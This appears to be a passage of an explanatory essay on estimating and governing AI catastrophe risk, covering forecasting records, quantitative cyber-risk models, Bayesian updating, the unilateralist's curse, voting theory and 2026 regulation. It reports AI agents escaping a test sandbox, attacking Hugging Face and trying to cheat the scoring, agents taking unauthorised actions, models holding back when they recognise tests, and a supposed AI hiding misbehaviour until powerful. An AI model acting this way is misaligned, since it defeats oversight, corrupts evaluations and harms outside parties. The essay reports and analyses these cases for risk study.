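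These forecasts predate ChatGPT, which was released shortly after the tournament ended. In 2025 the institute compared the participants' short-range predictions with what had happened. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on other tests of AI, but neither was clearly more accurate than the other across all the questions that could be checked. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on a newer panel again seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

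This is a reason to distrust low estimates of the danger that assume powerful AI is far away, but a weaker reason to believe high estimates. A forecaster can be wrong about how soon a machine will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that such a machine would be easy to control.

Even a forecaster with an excellent record on short-term questions may be badly wrong about extinction, because errors about very unlikely events barely affect tournament scores. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 50%, someone who says 60% does worse by 0.01 points on average than someone who says 50%. If the true chance is 0.1%, someone who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten but does worse by only 0.00008 points, which would be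 hard to notice in a record built mostly on elections and economic data.

A long series of rare events would reveal such errors, but no such series exists for extinction. At least one of 100 independent events would happen 95% of the time if each had a 3% chance, but only 32% of the time if each had a 0.38% chance.

### Building an estimate from parts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts the Reactor Safety Study's event trees and fault trees to AI in a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies that method to cyberattacks.

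1. Choose the scenarios. Combining kinds of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, which the researchers cut to nine, including phishing by amateurs and spying by the most capable states.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage.
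3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who don't use AI, from past cases and industry reports. As a check, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert for review, and he objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce, so the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
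5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat many times to get a range for the yearly damage.

The fifth step takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one scenario about ransomware attacks on smaller firms. To cover the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

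On the ransomware scenario, where the two could be compared, the probabilities given by experts simulated with a language model differed from those of real experts by 6% on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. The method multiplies these quantities together, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimate. The real experts' estimate of how much AI adds to the risk was in places more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

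In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage, while in the other two it seemed to reduce it. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent reductions partly to the language model, which suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and sometimes replaced a range that had a long upper tail with a narrower one. The reductions look more like a fault in the method than evidence that AI makes spying less harmful. The researchers rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

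Numerical estimates are still worth making because they can turn out to be wrong, whereas someone who predicts a "significant" increase in damage can nearly always claim to have been right. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and damage stays the same, Murray and colleagues would look for the mistake.

### How modest errors multiply

Here is an invented chain of steps that ends in a pandemic. The last two columns show what happens if every step is half or twice as likely as the analyst thinks.

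| Step | Estimate | Half as likely | Twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that wants to cause a pandemic gets a capable AI | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| The AI's safeguards fail | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| The group makes a deadly virus | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| It releases the virus before anyone stops it | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| The virus spreads worldwide | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| All five | 0.1% | 0.003% | 3.2% |

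An expert could easily be wrong by a factor of two about any of these steps, but the highest total is about 1,000 times the lowest.

When an estimate is made by multiplying several steps together, the errors often partly cancel. Suppose there are five steps, the true value of each is equally likely to be half or twice its estimate, and the errors are independent. The final estimate is then wrong by a factor of two in 20 of the 32 possible cases, by a factor of eight in ten, and by a factor of 32 in two. But if the same people estimate every step, a general tendency to optimism or alarm will push all the errors in one direction.

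Success at different steps can also have a common cause. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a brilliant biologist or a poor one. With the brilliant one, the group has a 19% chance of making the virus and a 45% chance of releasing it. With the poor one, the chances are 1% and 5%. The averages are still 10% and 25%, but the chance of both is 4.3% instead of 2.5%, which raises the chance of the whole chain from 0.1% to 0.17%. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded, but they don't account for more people possibly attempting an attack once it becomes easier.

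More seriously, a chain describes only one route to disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the need for something like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line, but set it at zero for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare events cause most of the damage, and that it doesn't produce a single figure for a system's total risk. These limits are tolerable for ordinary cybercrime, but they leave out most of what someone would want to know about extinction.

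### Updating the estimate after a test

Jackson and colleagues want to use probability models called Bayesian networks for risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead to it. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others, which are recalculated with Bayes' theorem. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as an example, and Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network to combine their steps. The main attraction of these networks is that an analyst can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and revise the answer as they change.

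Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack. They have a test that detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A positive result raises their estimate to 67%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%.

Suppose that some models recognise the test and hold back, so the test detects the ability only 40% of the time. A negative result then lowers the probability only to 14%. Officials who didn't know this would think the risk was about a third of what it is. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others in their models if they included it, because hidden abilities would make all the estimates too low at once.

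### Whether governments should use the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we have no sound basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves forecasters with personal judgment. We can sensibly trust the judgment of someone with a good record, but nobody can build a record of predicting events this rare.

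Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe may be wrong, and also that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept even if they don't share its fears. An expert's hunch is not such a reason, even when it is written as 5%. The percentage may even do harm, because it looks like a measurement and legislators can give it more weight than a guess deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

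Most of the evidence supports doubts about estimates of AI catastrophe. For example, the wording of survey questions affects the results, and Murray and colleagues warn against using their own exact numbers.

AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. Every policy, including doing nothing, is a bet on the future. In the invented example, a government that wants to save as many living people as it can and allows the technology now is acting as though the risk were below 2.5%. Officials who refuse to write down a number are still guessing, but nobody else can examine their guess. AI Impacts adds that its surveys refuted a common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

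This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that avoiding numbers is neutral, but it doesn't show that a government should treat a survey median as the probability of disaster. Officials can try several probabilities, as in robust decision making, and see whether the best choice changes. If the choice depends on whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, the government has to make a judgment, and it should say so instead of citing whichever estimate suits it.

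### What the incidents of 2026 imply

By 2026, people could draw on observed behaviour as well as opinion to judge how AI systems might misbehave. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited to investigate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

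The institute found that agents broke a rule in 8% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The result applies only to the agents and tasks tested. People who use AI for ordinary work could see a much lower rate, or a higher one if they give the AI more freedom. The 8% is also not the chance of a catastrophe, since an agent can break a rule without hurting anyone.

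To estimate how often large incidents will happen from how often small ones do, we would need to know how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents a year that each harm at least one person. If incidents that harm ten times as many people are ten times rarer, one that harms a million people will happen about once in 1,000 years. If they are a hundred times rarer, it will happen about once in a billion years. We can't reliably tell which is true from a few years of minor incidents. Extinction may not follow the pattern, because it might require an AI that deliberately avoids minor incidents until it is powerful enough to succeed.

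An incident can show that a step towards catastrophe is possible. Anyone whose low estimate assumed that AI agents wouldn't cooperate on an attack nobody had asked for should now raise it. How much to raise it depends on how surprising the incident was. Suppose a government gives equal weight to the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which averages 1.7%. Suppose people who believe the 3% would have given such an incident an 80% chance of happening by now, and people who believe the 0.38% would have given it 40%. By Bayes' theorem, the experts' estimate now gets two-thirds of the weight and the superforecasters' one-third, so the average rises to 2.1%. Raising it above 2.5% would take three independent incidents in total, each with those same probabilities.

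The 80% and 40% are invented. Real estimates are useful only if forecasters write them down before an incident, because afterward it is easy for people to believe they expected it.

Measuring what AI can do also became harder. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three values, ranging from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to over 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), and did not consider them robust. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A risk model that starts from AI ability includes all of this uncertainty, in addition to any uncertainty in its later steps.

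### Why AI is harder to assess than a reactor

Past failures are a less useful guide to future risk for AI than for nuclear reactors, because reactor designs last for decades while AI developers replace their systems within months. Jackson and colleagues describe how quickly attacks changed in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month, directing much of the work himself. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of its tactical operations. An analyst who based a model on the first case would have had to rebuild it before the end of the year. Ziosi and colleagues blame the pace of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus.

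Estimating the risk of an attack differs from estimating the risk of an equipment failure because attackers look for the weakest point. If defenders make one route harder, attackers try another, so an accurate estimate for each route may stop being accurate once defenders act on it. Attackers also change their methods for other reasons. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which became known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data and now increasingly just steals it. Attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so even the success rate of ordinary attacks is uncertain.

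People also disagree about what to compare advanced AI with. No earlier technology has come close to killing everyone, which suggests that the risk is low, though earlier technologies didn't make plans. When a much more capable species has spread into new territory, others have often died out, which suggests that the risk is high, but no other species was designed by the one it might replace. Kaplan and Garrick held that rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probability, but people assessing AI would first have to agree on which evidence is relevant.

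### Evidence that would narrow the range

For misuse, the best evidence would come from predictions that researchers publish in advance. Murray and colleagues want to publish such predictions for uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. One of their models also predicts that each ransomware attacker will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve every task in a benchmark called BountyBench. The predicted increase is large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and attacks don't increase, at least one of the estimates is wrong. A confirmed prediction would be harder to interpret, because attackers' tools and defenders' methods change at the same time.

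For loss of control, developers could report how often their agents take unsanctioned actions and how much harm results. They would also need to report the number of runs, because incidents can increase simply because more people use AI. It would be particularly useful to know how the rate changes as systems become more capable, and whether systems behave worse when they see no sign that anyone is watching. Higher estimates of risk would be harder to defend if more capable systems broke fewer rules even when unobserved, as would lower estimates if those systems broke more rules but hid it better.

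Evidence on how much safety work reduces the risk may be even more useful, because the value of waiting depends on that reduction. In the invented example, if ten years of work removed nine-tenths of the risk instead of half, the delay would be worthwhile at any starting risk above 1.4%. If the work removed only a tenth, the starting risk would have to be above 12.5%.

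## Who should decide, and how differing views are combined

Even with better risk estimates, someone has to choose one and act on it. For advanced AI, that is usually the company that built the system. Developers write their own capability thresholds, and Anthropic has weakened its pledge to pause. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), much of the demand for public control comes from concern that companies can decide for themselves which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable, while competing fiercely with one another.

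### When one optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that letting each developer decide alone can go wrong even if every developer cares only about the common good. Suppose five developers could each release a system, and the release would do harm. Each judges independently and has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release is good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is about a 58% chance that at least one of them releases the system.

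The 16% comes from a bell curve. If the release has a true value of −1 and the developers' errors have a standard deviation of 1, a developer misjudges it only when the error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. If each of N developers has a chance p of making this mistake, the chance of a release is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
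| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the highest estimate of an action's value decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's worth. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get better, but its highest estimate gets further from the truth. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

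The 58% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they probably share some of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, five developers would be no more likely than one to release the system. But developers also profit from releases, which gives each a reason to judge them favorably. If that raised each developer's chance of error to 30%, and the errors were still independent, the chance of a release would be 83%.

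### Remedies, and the trouble with vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The developers can share their evidence and reasoning, they can each allow for the curse when forming a judgment, or they can keep their own opinions but let the group decide ("comply in action, defy in thought", in the paper's words). The table shows how well some of these remedies would work for the five developers if their errors are again independent.

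| How the five decide | Chance of releasing the harmful system |
|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% |
| The tallest person decides for all | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% |

The rule that the tallest person decides is a joke, but it illustrates that even an arbitrary decision-maker is better than letting everyone act alone. The group could also agree on a procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

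Developers who can't communicate can still be more cautious. Each should ask what the release is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model with four developers, each should release only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. The chance of releasing a system with a true value of −1 then falls from 50% to 9%, while a system with a true value of +1 is still released 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the curse isn't a flaw in agents as such. But to make this adjustment, each developer must know roughly how many others could act and how wrong its own estimate might be, and an overconfident developer is the least likely to adjust.

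*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support this distrust of people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit the difficulty. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and a vote among officials with access would probably have stopped him. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that some defiance did them good. The historical argument is good for leaks and new ideas but weak for technologies that could kill everyone, because a society can benefit on average from people who act alone only if it survives their mistakes.

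Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one person's mistake can block a beneficial release. If a release has a true value of +1 and each of the five can block it, the chance that at least one does is again 58%. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have this power, and Bostrom and colleagues treat its use as the same curse in reverse. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes giving vetoes to a body instead of one official and fixing in advance what triggers them. That reduces the risk of a veto based on bias or self-interest, but someone still has to write the triggers before knowing what the technology will do.

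People may also veto a project for reasons other than its danger. In the economic model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household can stop AI development by permanently giving up some of its consumption. If it can't buy a share in the gains from AI and is risk-averse enough, it stops development even when the gains to society exceed the losses. If it can buy a share and would give up little consumption by using its veto, it lets development go ahead. So a government that wants support for a worthwhile technology may do better to share the profits than to take away the veto.

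### Three voters and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting avoids both faults when there are two options, but it may not give an answer when there are three options. Suppose Anna, Boris and Chloe are voting on the invented technology.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Deploy now | Delay | Ban |
| Boris | Delay | Ban | Deploy now |
| Chloe | Ban | Deploy now | Delay |

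Anna is ill and wants the technology soon. Boris wants to delay it ten years for safety work. Chloe wants a ban, but she thinks the safety work is useless, so if there is no ban she would rather deploy now than lose ten years of cures. Deploying now beats delay, delay beats a ban, and a ban beats deploying now, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result. If the first vote is between deploying and delaying, and the winner then faces a ban, the ban wins. If the first vote is between deploying and a ban, and the winner then faces delay, delay wins.

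Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that this is more than a defect of majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and we want a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a ranking for society. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
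- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Dropping the fourth condition is a common way out, but then removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Three voters rank deploying first, delay second and a ban last, while two rank delay first, a ban second and deploying last. Delay wins with seven points to deploying's six and the ban's two. Without the ban on the ballot, deploying beats delay by three votes to two. With the ban still on the ballot, the three could also make deploying win by dishonestly ranking delay last. Baum (2024) notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that, under common conditions, no voting system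 can remove the incentive to vote tactically, a result that goes back to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.

The theorem doesn't imply that democratic decisions are meaningless, or that cycles are common. An odd number of voters choosing among three options can't produce a cycle if they agree that one option is a compromise and nobody ranks it last. The cycle here depends on Chloe's unusual view of delay. The theorem also applies only to rankings. A government that can compare how much each person stands to gain or lose has more information. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, leads to a sum of welfare, which can't produce cycles, but the government then needs a way to measure welfare that people will accept.

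### Whose views count

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, asks whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. A voting rule settles only the last of these questions. Baum was writing about AI systems that would take their ethics from society, but notes that the same issues arise in any collective choice.

Standing matters most in the invented example, because counting future people makes waiting the best choice instead of allowing the technology now. Future people can't vote, so someone has to decide whether to represent them and who will speak for them. Children can't vote either, though about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and a child has more years to lose in a disaster than most voters.

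Elections measure people's views by their votes, and markets measure them by how much they spend, so the rich have more influence in a market. A company that judges public support by its sales therefore gives more weight to the views of the rich than an election would.

Baum mainly argues that the designers can't avoid these choices by asking society, because society has no procedure for answering until the designers have made them. For example, women in many countries gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that the case for building society's views into AI is weaker than it looks, since the designers' own ethics shape the AI anyway. This is a fair criticism of a company that claims to be neutral, but it is weaker against a government, which already has an electorate and courts and can change its procedures when people object.

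### When one person is unsure which ethical view is right

An official may be uncertain about ethics as well as the facts. One approach is to give each ethical theory a probability and choose the option with the highest average value across the theories, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the official is 90% confident that only people now alive count and 10% confident that future people count equally. Waiting ten years loses 60 million lives on the first view and gains about 500 billion on the second, assuming 10¹⁴ future people. Weighted by the official's confidence in each view, waiting gains about 50 billion lives on average. It would still come out ahead on average if the official gave the second view only a 1 in 8,000 chance. Cremer and Kemp, two critics of how researchers study existential risk, cite work showing that total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone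 who will ever live, tends to dominate such calculations when the future population is large.

The result assumes that a life has the same value on both views, but neither view provides a way to compare its units with the other's. The official could instead score the options on each view from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If a permanent ban is among the options, waiting then scores highest overall only if the official is more than about 55% confident that future people count. Nobody has found a scale that everyone accepts, and it makes little sense to present either answer as what ethics requires.

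Bostrom has suggested a parliament instead. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how credible the official finds it, and the imaginary members bargain. Members representing people alive today might accept a delay if the government spent the ten years getting safer tools to the sick. Both sides could prefer this to either opening position. A view with one seat in 8,000 could not dictate the result. But the bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. Members who want the technology now have little reason to compromise if it goes ahead by default, but strong reason to do so if the default is a ban.

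### The public and the experts

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group has too much influence over the study of existential risk. The most influential approach in the field combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and a belief in the value of becoming more than human. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. The approach also affects what counts as a danger. Most people would be surprised that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress.

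Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for letting the public judge these risks. Humanity's survival is a shared project, so anyone who wants to exclude people from it needs a compelling argument. Diverse groups are also better at solving problems, and sometimes outperform groups whose members are individually more accurate. And democracy limits harm, because voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might sacrifice them.

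The argument about accuracy is the most doubtful for technical questions. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 1,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 74% of the time, but this falls to 26% if each voter's chance is 49%. Someone who has never studied AI could easily have less than a 50% chance of being right, and people who follow the same news don't make independent errors.

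Some evidence supports the argument about harm. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But they describe how the United States, a democracy, gave one person the power to launch a nuclear war, so elections alone are not a sufficient safeguard.

One argument for delegating the decision to an agency is that it can employ people to spend weeks studying test reports. Few voters have reason to do this, because a single vote hardly ever changes a result. Some of the evidence, such as how a system might help someone make a virus, is too dangerous to publish, so voters couldn't study it anyway. An agency can also apply one standard to every company, and its staff don't face an election before the benefits of caution appear. Regulators already set the acceptable rate of engine failure for aircraft, and air travel is very safe.

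But experts have their own interests. Brookhaven, for example, chose the physicists who reviewed its collider. They knew more physics than their critics, but knowing physics doesn't make someone a better judge of what risk other people should bear.

That suggests having specialists estimate the risk, while elected representatives or a citizens' assembly decide how much risk to accept and how many years of benefits to give up for a safer technology. The two tasks overlap, since specialists choose which dangers to study, but dividing them at least makes it clear who is answerable for what. Cremer and Kemp want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and then win approval from a wider group of citizens.

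Their examples of such assemblies concern climate change, where members recommended wide-ranging policies and laws against the destruction of ecosystems. Members of an assembly on AI would need to be able to question experts from several sides, and there would need to be enough members to reflect public opinion reliably. If 45% of the public would support releasing an AI system after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 100 people would still have a majority in favour about 13% of the time.

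### What people say about acceptable AI risk

Surveys are quicker, and some include direct questions about risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

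If catastrophe means extinction, reducing the risk from 5% to 0.5% would save 360 million expected lives. In the invented example, a ten-year delay loses 100 million lives, fewer than it would save, which supports the 80%. A 50-year delay would lose 500 million, more than it would save. But Noetel doesn't mention any deaths caused by waiting, and people who hear only about the danger can hardly weigh it against those deaths. The answers about a 1% risk are more informative because the question included a benefit in return for the risk. The public was divided on it, whereas Häggström expected the average person to refuse such a risk even for a thousand years of life.

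Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. The Future of Life Institute published it the same month as its call for a ban. Respondents read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and a note that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop it or that developers should first confirm that it is safe and controllable, and 30% said that it should never be developed. Yet 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to.

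The institute's views are a reason for caution, but the note gave both sides. A bigger problem is that respondents could support several policies at once without giving anything up. Just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters, observes that pollsters have rarely measured public preferences on AI oversight against the trade-offs involved.

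Bryson Gillette asked respondents who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. They most often chose international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies, with companies fourth.

People can believe a danger exists and still accept it. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of Australians think AI poses a risk of human extinction within twenty years, but it doesn't show how large a risk they would accept. People also don't necessarily act on such beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them, behind topics such as jobs and children. So politicians who ignore the majority on catastrophic risk may not lose many votes over it.

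### Who can stop a release

By October 2026, the European Commission had the strongest formal powers over general-purpose AI. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission answers to European governments and the European Parliament, so people elsewhere have no say. Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall can't undo a catastrophe or retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

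American states rely more on disclosure, as California does with SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). State legislators represent only their own residents, though a company would find it hard to vary its safety practices by state. Audits can make such laws more effective by showing whether a company has followed its policy, but an auditor has no grounds to stop a company that faithfully follows a reckless one.

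At the federal level, the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes an agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Americans are represented only through the president, and because the accord is voluntary, it gives nobody outside a company the power to block a release. A board committee could block one, but directors owe their duties mainly to the company.

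Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who watch a system during training can notice problems months before a regulator would learn of them. But they represent the public only if they are free to tell it what they find, and they can stop a release only if the company agrees in advance to accept their decision.

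None of these arrangements prevents the unilateralist's curse between countries, where the government most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their governments represent at most about a fifth of the world's people, and neither can veto a release in the other country. But each can restrain its own developers, and Bostrom and colleagues would try sharing evidence about incidents before other remedies.
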